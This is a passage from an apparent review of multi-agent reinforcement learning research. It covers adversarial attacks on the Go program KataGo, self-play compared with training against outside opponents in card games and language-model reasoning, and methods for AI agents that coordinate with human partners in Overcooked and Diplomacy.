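In luigi's forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests what the networks may have learned. To judge whether a group is safe, a network may in effect start at one stone, follow the group in every direction, and add up the eyes and liberties it passes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so if it has only one eye, the network counts that eye again on every lap, and a group that the opponent can capture looks safe. Wu estimates that this shortcut works for more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so self-play puts little pressure on a network to learn anything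 better.

Counting an eye twice is particularly harmful. A discussion in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training games, whatever surrounds them. A network that counts two eyes will therefore predict with near certainty that the group is safe. Extra liberties are weaker evidence of safety, since a group with many liberties can still die.

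Wu's account is an informed guess, but it fits some of what Wang and colleagues saw inside KataGo. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The network's internal signals were similar up to a certain layer, then differed sharply in a few places. Adversarial training changed the signals in those places. The transformer result suggests that other kinds of network can learn a similar shortcut.

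Practice against an adversary could fix the shortcut only for the kinds of ring that adversary builds. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, Tseng and colleagues' plain-language account of their work, lists some ways rings differ, such as the kind of eye they contain, whether the group inside is alive, and whether they enclose another ring. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring, and nine adversaries would show the defender very few of them.

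The nine adversaries were also closely related. Each started from the one before, and training does not reward an adversary for finding a second attack once it has one that works. The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 were weak and rarely beat the defender when it used 16 or more search steps, so the defender may have learned little from the games that followed.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence. In simple games, larger populations of opponents did increase the training an attacker needed. But these cyclic attacks are all nearly the same to a human player, who could almost certainly answer the rest after learning to answer one. The defender seems to have needed separate practice for each variation, which is the case where $g$ is small and adding rounds achieves little. Variety would help most if it led the network to stop relying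 on the shortcut and learn how rings work, but nine rounds were not enough for that.

Smaller games hint at what might be missing. Kong and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program on Chomp, in which a winning player must always leave the opponent a position of one mathematically defined type. Self-play produced strong players that did not do this consistently. When they added correct moves from an exact solution to the training, the program played whole games perfectly on a 10-by-11 board and almost perfectly on a 9-by-10 one. Nobody has an exact solution for full-size Go, so designers of Go programs have to rely on opponents to reveal mistakes.

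Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to find attacks, since finding them was the bottleneck. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a policy handles badly, without training an adversary. Other suggestions are to replace self-play with PSRO or with DeepNash, a method that approximates an equilibrium and has worked in the board game Stratego, or to keep updating the defender while attackers probe it. Tseng and colleagues tested none of these in Go.

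### Newer versions and other tests

KataGo has improved since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. KataGo's training site added two strong new networks in March and April 2026, the second considerably larger than the May 2024 version. Later in 2026, the developers released a transformer-based design, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits with significantly stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These gains are weak evidence of robustness. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may all share a weakness. Circular groups are still among the problems Wu discusses in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

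In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, losing the first game of a three-game series and winning the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). His victory is also weak evidence on this question. He seems to have won by playing ordinary Go well, so the result is better evidence about KataGo's strength than about its blind spots.

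A 2026 experiment outside Go found that attacks have to be tailored to the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 learned attackers that distort what an agent observes. The attackers all used the same method with different training settings. For each defence, the researchers picked out the 5% of settings that did the most damage, about 22 of them, and measured how far two such lists $A$ and $B$ overlapped:

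$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap between the lists is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. It was low, so the settings that worked best against one defence were mostly not the best against another. A designer who tests a new defence only with attacks tuned against an old one is therefore likely to overestimate the new defence's robustness.

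## Does practice against outsiders carry over to unfamiliar players and tasks?

Most players that a deployed program meets play in unfamiliar ways, but they don't search for its weaknesses as a trained adversary does.

The change can be in the player or in the task. With $v_G(\pi,\rho)$ for the learner's average score in game $G$, generalisation to new players of that game is the average over a group $Q$ of opponents that the learner never met in training:

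$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim Q}\big[v_G(\pi,\rho)\big]$$

A new task $T$ has different rules and may have no opponent, so the measure is the average of a task score $u_T(\pi)$ over a set of tasks. A language model can attempt both a card game and a maths problem because it reads both as text, whereas a program that can only choose among the moves of one card game cannot attempt the maths problem.

In both cases, a designer can train the learner against itself or against outsiders, meaning opponents that are neither the learner nor saved copies of it.

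### Outsiders in Exploding Kittens

Ananda Kumar tested how well a learner generalised to new players. The pool of training opponents started with 30 outsiders: programs trained with five different algorithms, a hand-written bot and a player that moved at random. Every 10,000 games, a new copy of the learner joined the pool permanently. By the end of training, after 1.25 million games, copies outnumbered outsiders by about four to one.

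Two training recipes differed in a single setting. One chose opponents from the whole pool. The other ignored the copies 40% of the time and chose only among the outsiders. If the ordinary rule picks an outsider with probability $q$, the second recipe plays outsiders in a share of games equal to

$$0.4+0.6\,q$$

Near the end of training this share was 58%, which implies that $q$ was about 0.29. The setting therefore probably doubled the learner's late practice against outsiders. (Ananda Kumar did not record the share for the recipe without the minimum, but a similar recipe with 26 outsiders ended at 31%.)

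The finished agents then played two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model received the same information as the agents, as text, and chose from the same list of legal moves. The table covers the agents from these two recipes that reached a final playoff of 20 trained agents.

| Measure | No minimum | 40% minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models' wins against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
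| Agents' wins against random play | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Agents' wins against the hand-written bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Mean rank in the playoff (1 is best) | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Number of agents in the playoff | 5 | 3 |

The minimum halved the language models' win rate. All three agents trained with it beat the models in at least 92.5% of games, while the five trained without it won at most 87.2%. The comparison covers 3,200 games, too many for lucky cards to explain the gap. But the eight agents are saved copies from two training runs, one with the minimum and one without, and a second pair of runs might give a different gap by chance.

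The results against random play and the bot are weaker evidence of generalisation, because both opponents were in the training pool. More practice against an opponent should improve results against it.

The language models were new to the agents, but they were also weak. Qwen won 50% of its games against random play, and Gemma won 66%. Both rarely used one of the strongest moves in the game. A player who owes extra turns can play an Attack card to pass them all to the opponent and add two more. The trained agents used 32% of their Attack cards this way, Gemma 4% and Qwen less than 1%, although the language models' instructions included the rule.

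Ananda Kumar suggests that outsiders with different styles prepare an agent for unfamiliar play. A simpler explanation is that extra practice against weak opponents may just teach an agent to beat weak players more reliably, whatever their style. The five kinds of program among the outsiders had trained only against random play, and they won 63% to 84% of games against it, compared with 86% to 94% for the playoff agents. The tests did not include a strong player with an unfamiliar style, which would help to separate the two explanations. Ananda Kumar also did not try other values of the 40% setting, so the explanation based on style remains untested.

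Another recipe complicates the pattern. Its agents started from random weights, and their only outsider was the random player, which they met in 3% of games by the end of training. The language models won 12.4% of games against these agents, slightly less than the 14.8% they won against agents from the recipe with 30 outsiders and no minimum. In this comparison, near-pure self-play did at least as well as a moderate amount of outside practice, although the two recipes also started from different policies.

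### The price against peers

The agents trained with the minimum finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff, while those trained without it finished 9th, 13th, 14th, 15th and 19th. Some drop in playoff performance is to be expected, because each game against a weak outsider replaces one against a strong copy, and the playoff opponents resemble the copies.

The ranks exaggerate this disadvantage because they are based on matches won, and an agent won a match by taking more than half of 2,000 games. Many matches were close, and even the undefeated champion won only 54.5% of its games. Agents trained with the minimum won 26% of their matches, and those trained without it won 33%. All of them had already survived two earlier rounds that cut the field from 100 saved agents to 20.

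The champion among the trained agents was also strong against outsiders. It was first trained to copy six versions of one program and then trained without the minimum. It beat the language models in 92.2% of games, which is within the margin of error of the best result. Across all 20 agents, however, rank among peers predicted almost nothing about rank against the language models. The correlation was −0.12, and chance alone often produces a figure that size with so few agents. A designer who cares about both kinds of opponent therefore has to test against both.

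In the card game Big 2, by contrast, a learner trained only against a rule-based bot did worse against unfamiliar players than one trained by self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* tested both learners against two players that neither had met in training, one that moved at random and one that always played its weakest legal cards. The bot-trained learner won 83.9% of games against the random player and 55.4% against the other, while the self-play learner won 90.1% and 64.8%. Self-play also did better against both players with a second learning algorithm.

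That comparison favours self-play for a reason unrelated to the opponent. In self-play the learner controlled all four seats and learned from the decisions made in each, while against the bot it controlled only one. The number of games was the same, so self-play gave the learner roughly four times as many decisions to learn from.

### From card games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and general reasoning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move. They received a reward only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

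One model plays both sides. If $R_p$ is the result for player $p$ and $b_{G,p}$ is a running average of that player's results in game $G$, everything the model wrote as that player gets the score

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

Training uses these scores the way GRPO uses its own. The separate averages account for the advantage of moving first in some games. Without them, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their maths score fell from 35% to 12%, so self-play alone was not enough.

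With the separate averages, the average score across eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, although the game training included no maths problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits of reasoning. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare the case of folding, which loses one chip, with the case of calling, which loses two. The model can likewise split an equation into cases and check each one.

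To look for such habits, they used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, 72% of the game records and 71% of the maths solutions contained case-by-case analysis. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions, which is consistent with the model using them mainly where they fit. Maths scores rose as these habits became more common, which fits the explanation but does not prove that the habits caused the improvement.

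### Self-play against three fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues then compared self-play with training against a random player, against Mistral-Small-3 and against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player did not improve reasoning. Training against either language model helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those from self-play.

| Training step | Wins against Gemini, when training against Gemini | Wins against the model's own version from 16 steps earlier, in self-play |
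| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini learned to exploit a fixed opponent, while the self-play model kept facing new problems. The reasoning scores support the claim about self-play better than the win rates do. A rising win rate against Gemini could come from better play as easily as from a trick that works only against Gemini. In self-play, a win rate near 50% is almost automatic because the two versions of the model are only 16 steps apart. The later version's margin over the earlier one fell from 2.3 points to 0.9, which may even mean that improvement was slowing.

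A plausible reason the gains levelled off is that the model learned a narrow strategy that worked only on Gemini. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by switching the model to a different fixed opponent once its gains had stopped. Lopsided games don't explain the plateau. Ignoring draws, a 62.5% win rate gives a variance of 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the model could still learn plenty from the results late in training. It had less to learn from at the start, when it won no games.

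The choice of opponent also accounts for only part of the overall gain. Another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, without playing an opponent itself. Its average rose to 39.7%, a gain more than half as large as the one from self-play.

Models that already had more training gained less. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on reasoning problems improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Part of a base model's gain may therefore come from learning to follow instructions and answer questions, which other training also teaches. Results on three unfamiliar games suggest the same. Game training raised the base model's average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash from 19% to 72%, but an instruction-tuned model without game training already averaged 66%.

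### What the reward teaches

A habit that wins in self-play may not be useful elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRATAGEM* that a model gets the same reward for winning with "King beats Queen" as for winning by listing cases and comparing their expected values, although only the second method is useful in a maths problem.

They reran Liu and colleagues' method with its official code, and the transfer was uneven. The score on the Minerva Math test rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, it fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the fall is a difference of two answers. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question, which makes their figure less noisy. Still, the rerun gives some reason to doubt that the gain on any single test will repeat.

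Feng and colleagues kept self-play and changed the reward. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives each a score $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 for how general the reasoning is. It also gives a score $\psi$ between −1 and 1 for whether the reasoning develops during the game. Training then uses

$$A_{\text{new}}=\varphi A_{\text{game}}+0.2\,\psi$$

where $A_{\text{game}}$ is the earlier score based on the result. If a model wins using only facts about kings and queens, $\varphi$ is near 0 and the win has little effect on what it learns. If it wins through general reasoning, the win counts in full.

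With this reward, the AMC-23 score rose to 60%, while Minerva Math stayed about the same, at 41.5%. The type of opponent had not changed, so how well game training transfers depends on more than the opponent. But the new reward includes GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4 prefers.

### Self-play against an expert

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training by self-play with training against fixed expert opponents, using the same language model, Qwen3-4B, and learning method for both. The table shows the results of training on tic-tac-toe. Scores are normalised, higher is better, and scores for the competitive games average the results of moving first and moving second.

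| Test game | Self-play | Fixed expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Leduc poker | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The model trained against the expert played tic-tac-toe better than the self-play model, at least against the strong search program used for testing. Self-play carried over better to Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In poker, the expert-trained model did better at Kuhn and about equally well at Leduc. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an opponent that improves with the learner is essential for generalisation, a stronger claim than these figures support.

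After training on Kuhn poker, the model that practised against a fixed expert scored 76 in that game when moving first and 16 when moving second, a little below the self-play model's 79 and 22. It scored zero on all five other games. A weak but functioning player would normally score some points, so the model may have stopped producing usable moves outside poker. If so, the zeros reflect a training failure, which the fixed opponent may have contributed to, and are little evidence of which strategies carry over.

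### A stronger outsider

*GIFT* compares training against two outsiders, Qwen3-14B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but does not include self-play. In its tic-tac-toe tests against Gemini, the learner trained against Qwen succeeded 75% of the time despite never having played Gemini, while the learner trained only against Gemini succeeded 46% of the time. Qwen was also the better tic-tac-toe player, succeeding in 66% of direct games against Gemini.

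The effect on other tasks was smaller. The average score on four tests of knowledge, writing and social reasoning was 29.6% after training against Gemini and 35.0% after training against Qwen. Maths scores were higher after training against Gemini, at 25.8% compared with 22.4% for Qwen. In Who's the Spy, a game in which players try to identify the one person with a different secret word, changing the training opponent made little difference to performance in the game or on the other tests.

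*GIFT* describes the effect on general tests as relatively small. The 5.4-point rise is small compared with 29 points at tic-tac-toe, but it isn't negligible, and more than half of it came from one test, SocialIQA. SocialIQA questions have three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The model scored only 27.6% before training, probably because it was failing to answer in the required format. Some of its later improvement may therefore come from following instructions better rather than from better social reasoning.

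### Do the results conflict?

Practice against outsiders helped in Exploding Kittens, while self-play did better in Big 2 and in Liu and colleagues' reasoning tests. These results are compatible because the experiments used outsiders in different ways.

| Experiment | Outsiders in the training being compared | Share of games against them | What the test changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding Kittens, 40% minimum | 30 | 58% near the end | The player |
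| Big 2, fixed opponent | 1 | 100% | The player |
| SPIRAL, fixed opponents | 1 per run | 100% | The task |
| MARSHAL, fixed experts | 1 per run | 100% | The game |
| GIFT | 1 per run | 100% | The player and the task |

Exploding Kittens is the only one of these cases in which the learner also kept practising against itself. Its 30 outsiders also varied more in their play than a single opponent would, so a trick that worked on one was less likely to work on the rest. Epstein's alternation of lessons and practice also combined an outside player with self-play, and it prepared Hoyle better than either did alone. In the other experiments with a self-play comparison, one outsider replaced self-play entirely. SCO-PAL was one of these, and self-play came out ahead there too. Outsiders may therefore be more useful as an addition to self-play than as a substitute for it. This is a guess, because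 the experiments used different games and learners, and a direct test could easily overturn it.

The tests also measure different skills, so the best training method for new players may not be the best one for new tasks. An agent that learns to exploit careless card play will win more games against weak language models, but that skill won't help it with algebra. A habit of working through cases may help with algebra without winning many more card games.

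A controlled comparison would train the same language model on the same games, with an equal number of the learner's own decisions in every version. It would separately vary the share of games against outsiders, from none to all, and the number of different outsiders, from one to perhaps 30. Each version would need several training runs. Every trained model would then face weak and strong unfamiliar players, unfamiliar games, and the same maths and reasoning tests. Another copy of the model, trained only to follow instructions and give answers in the right form, would show how much of any gain came from that training alone.

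None of these studies tested whether self-play still produces the best maths scores when the alternative is a mixture of 30 outsiders. Yuan and colleagues came closest, but they gave the maths and reasoning tests only to their self-play models. If self-play scored higher than the mixture, having an opponent that improves with the learner would seem important in itself. If the mixture did as well, the problem with training against Gemini was probably that the model had only one opponent.

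## When the partner must also cooperate

In a two-player zero-sum game, a learner that prepares for a perfect opponent loses nothing if the real opponent makes mistakes. When both players want the same result, however, one player's mistakes can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the learner takes a branch expecting 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it takes a branch worth 8 points if its partner chooses well, but the partner errs and both get 1, the lowest score available.

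Let $U(\pi,\rho)$ be the reward both players receive when the learner plays $\pi$ and its partner plays $\rho$. If the learner counts on the partner's best reply, $\rho^+$, then

$$U(\pi,\rho)\le U(\pi,\rho^+)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

so the partner can only match the learner's expectations or disappoint them, which is the reverse of the minimax guarantee.

### The most harmful partner

Carroll and colleagues ran their experiments in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each soup. Suppose the learner can either pass onions to its partner across a counter or take them to the pot without help. The table gives made-up payoffs, which both cooks receive.

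| | Partner uses the onions | Partner ignores them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner passes onions | 2 | 0 |
| Learner carries onions | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case training pairs the learner with a partner that ignores the onions, so the learner learns not to rely on partners and always carries the onions itself. This guarantees a reward of 1, half of what the pair could earn by cooperating. Passing the onions is better with any partner that uses them more than half the time, and a real partner has every reason to use them, since it loses as much as the learner does when it ignores them.

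Worst-case training can also teach the learner nothing. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the learner chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. As before, both receive the same payoff.

| | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that wants the learner to score badly always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer A, B or any mixture of them. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own interests in the game.

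### Rational policy gradient

Their remedy is to allow the adversary only those policies that are a best response to some possible partner. If $O(\pi)$ is the adversary's goal, here the learner's score with the sign reversed, the adversary solves

$$\max_\pi O(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi'$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. If the learner always plays A, the adversary can still hurt it by playing D, which is the best response to B. But now the learner can do something about it, by playing B more often. It ends up playing each half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against every partner the rule allows. In a two-player zero-sum game the rule makes no difference, because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the learner.

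The rule prevents the partner from sabotaging the learner, but the learner can still learn not to rely on its partner. In the onion game, a partner loses nothing by ignoring the onions if the learner always carries them. Ignoring them is therefore a best response to that learner, so the rule allows it, and worst-case training still teaches the learner to carry the onions itself.

Searching through every possible partner $\pi'$ would be impractical, so rational policy gradient trains one, called a manipulator. The adversary tries to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the adversary picks up habits that harm the learner. Each round of training works like this:

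1. Copy the adversary, and train the copy for one or more steps to score well with the manipulator.
2. Pair the copy with the learner and record the learner's score.
3. Calculate how a small change to the manipulator would have altered the copy's training, and through it the learner's score. Change the manipulator in the direction that lowers that score.
4. Discard the copy, and train the real adversary for one step with the updated manipulator.

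The learner also keeps training to score well with the adversary. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the network settings of the adversary and the manipulator, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, the first and third steps are

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\phi),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi+\beta\nabla_\phi O(\theta')$$

In the example, the manipulator learns to play B, so the adversary learns to play D, which fails with a learner that plays A. The adversary also practices a little with the real learner, again trying to score well. Without this practice, the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for the learner's play.

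Lauffer and colleagues tested this in matrix games, a coin-collecting game called STORM, Overcooked, and small versions of the card game Hanabi. In STORM, two players collect red and green coins. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. The table gives results for a version where the players can't see each other's position. The regret attack searches for a rational adversary that plays well with some other policy but not with the learner.

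| Learner's training | Score in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary | Regret attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with the rule | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with the rule | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Every learner scores 0 against the unrestricted adversary because the adversary collects no coins, so that test can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. The simpler rational attack had little effect on the self-play policy, but the regret attack exposed a serious weakness, so a policy needs to be tested against more than one kind of attack.

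In a small Overcooked kitchen, a rational adversary cut a self-play policy's score from 240 to 4.6. The policy relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, which would be a sensible strategy with a different partner.

Sabotage also spoils attempts to build a varied population. One method rewards policies for scoring well with their own copies and badly with each other. In the same kitchen, its policies scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other, because they blocked the plates whenever they met a different partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) proposes an earlier remedy, CoMeDi, which makes it harder for an agent to tell which kind of partner it has. Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi's policies still blocked the plates, scoring 220 with their own copies and 2 with each other. With rational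 policy gradient, both scores were 240, which suggests that the kitchen has little room for genuinely different strategies.

Even so, CoMeDi did well in its own test with 25 people, beating the average score for playing with an expert human partner in one kitchen, so sabotage during training evidently doesn't always ruin the policy. Lauffer and colleagues tested their policies only with other programs. Their method took about three times as long as the same population training without manipulators, and they haven't proved that it always produces rational adversaries.

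### Practising with a model of people

Research on Overcooked began with the simpler question of whether agents that had practised only with other agents could work with people. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. These imitators were crude and sometimes repeated one move forever, so the researchers made them move at random whenever they got stuck. A learner practised with a copy of itself at first and gradually switched to an imitator, much as a poker program can train against a model of its opponent.

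Sixty people each played with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the model scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

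The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The imitation model also moves less predictably than a self-play partner, so the advantage may have come from the learner seeing more situations, whether or not the model resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training with a population hadn't helped. But that population had only three members, which may have been too few to provide much variety.

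### Half-trained partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a much larger population. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Train the learner with partners drawn at random from these 96 saved agents, which no longer change.

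Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter, and partners saved at different stages of training differ in skill. Because the partners never adapt, the learner has to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues then removed the untrained and half-trained partners and repeated the training. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

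| Test partner | All three stages | Fully trained partners only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| New untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row gives the full method an advantage, because its learner had practised with untrained partners. The first row is a fairer test, because neither learner had trained with an imitation of people. Variety in the partners' skill also mattered more than their number. A learner trained with partners from only four self-play runs, each saved at all three stages, delivered 8.4 soups when paired with the imitation of people, compared with 4.7 for one trained with 32 fully trained partners.

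The result held in a study with 114 people, who delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with the version trained without weaker partners. They also delivered more with it than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitation model, and they preferred it to all of them. But the imitation model had learned from about a third less data per kitchen than Carroll's, so the comparison doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues also removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, which leaves open how much each kind contributed.

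A half-trained cook follows a partly learned plan, so its mistakes are connected. This is closer to Epstein's practice contests than to her noisy trainers. But all 96 partners were learning the same task, and partners with different levels of skill don't prepare a learner for people with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook only tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

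### Conventions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players rarely make progress without temporary allies. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't discuss their plans.

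Suppose two allies can attack from the north with support from the south, or the other way round. Either plan works if both allies choose it. Self-play can settle on either one, and more training won't move the agents towards the plan people use, because agents that already agree gain nothing by switching.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%, it averaged 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games. SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two DORA runs with different random seeds were also incompatible, and each scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. General weakness can't explain these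 low scores, since each agent does well among its own copies.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from human habits. Let $\tau$ be a policy that imitates people and $u(\pi)$ the expected score of policy $\pi$. Each player maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

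where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities in $\pi$ differ from those in $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If action $a$ has expected score $Q(a)$, the best policy chooses it with probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

If people attack from the north 90% of the time and both plans are equally good, the policy also attacks from the north 90% of the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If attacking from the south is worth 0.1 more, the policy attacks from the south 23% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$ and almost always at $\lambda=0.01$. The penalty therefore preserves human conventions unless another plan is worth much more. Without the penalty, a policy that starts out human-like drifts away from human play as self-play continues.

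The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of $\lambda$ values but uses a very low one for its own moves, so it can play strongly while still predicting human-like behaviour from the others. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank by rating, out of 43 |
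| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus, larger penalties in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, wider range of penalties | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is convincing but the gap between Diplodocus and the best response is not. The evidence on the best response is clearer in games among programs, where it scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy blunders more than people do, and that an agent trained only against it learns to rely on those blunders. Poker programs that trained against a flawed model of their opponent had the same problem.

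### New partners in new kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. A habit such as walking to the third square from the left fails in most of them, so the agent has to learn habits that work across many kitchens.

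Jha and colleagues tested the agent with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, which had also trained there. E3T is a self-play method that adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the learner to predict what other players will do. People rated the agent the best partner overall, and it collided with them least. When the researchers paired agents in 100 new kitchens, E3T and fictitious co-play delivered nothing.

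The ratings and scores may differ because Jha's agent adapts more readily to people, even when they have a poor plan. E3T's high score suggests that random errors in a partner can be useful in cooperation, despite Epstein's mixed results with noisy opponents. But E3T combines noise with prediction, so the noise may explain only part of that score.

Two methods aim to help agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same prominent objects. Any partner can see those objects, so coordination depends less on private conventions, and the agents worked better with partners they had not met. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposes the learner to a varied set of suboptimal partners, and reports better coordination and fewer collisions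 in a study with 40 people.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train six agents by self-play across many kitchens and save each at an early, middle and late stage. They then train a learner in many kitchens with all the saved versions as partners. The learner also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next move, which depends partly on what its partner does.

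In a simpler task, two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. With new goal positions and new partners, agents trained by self-play across many layouts earned only about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Varied tasks alone had not stopped the self-play agents from forming private conventions. In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with agents trained by the combined method than with those trained by any of five other methods, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and Jha's method, and rated them more adaptable and less frustrating.

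The learner also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one position, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since that partner would probably add another. With a less trained partner, it tended to use the onion to complete a soup in the other pot, so that the pair would finish at least one soup. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's stage of training from the learner's internal signals. When the partners were people, the estimates loosely matched their self-reported experience.

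Removing the prediction task reduced scores with unfamiliar agents, so the partners and kitchens don't account for the whole improvement. Zhang and colleagues left E3T out of their comparison, although it had the highest score with people in Jha's study. They also didn't repeat the training without the early and middle partners. In Strouse's study, removing such partners more than halved the agent's score with the imitation of people.
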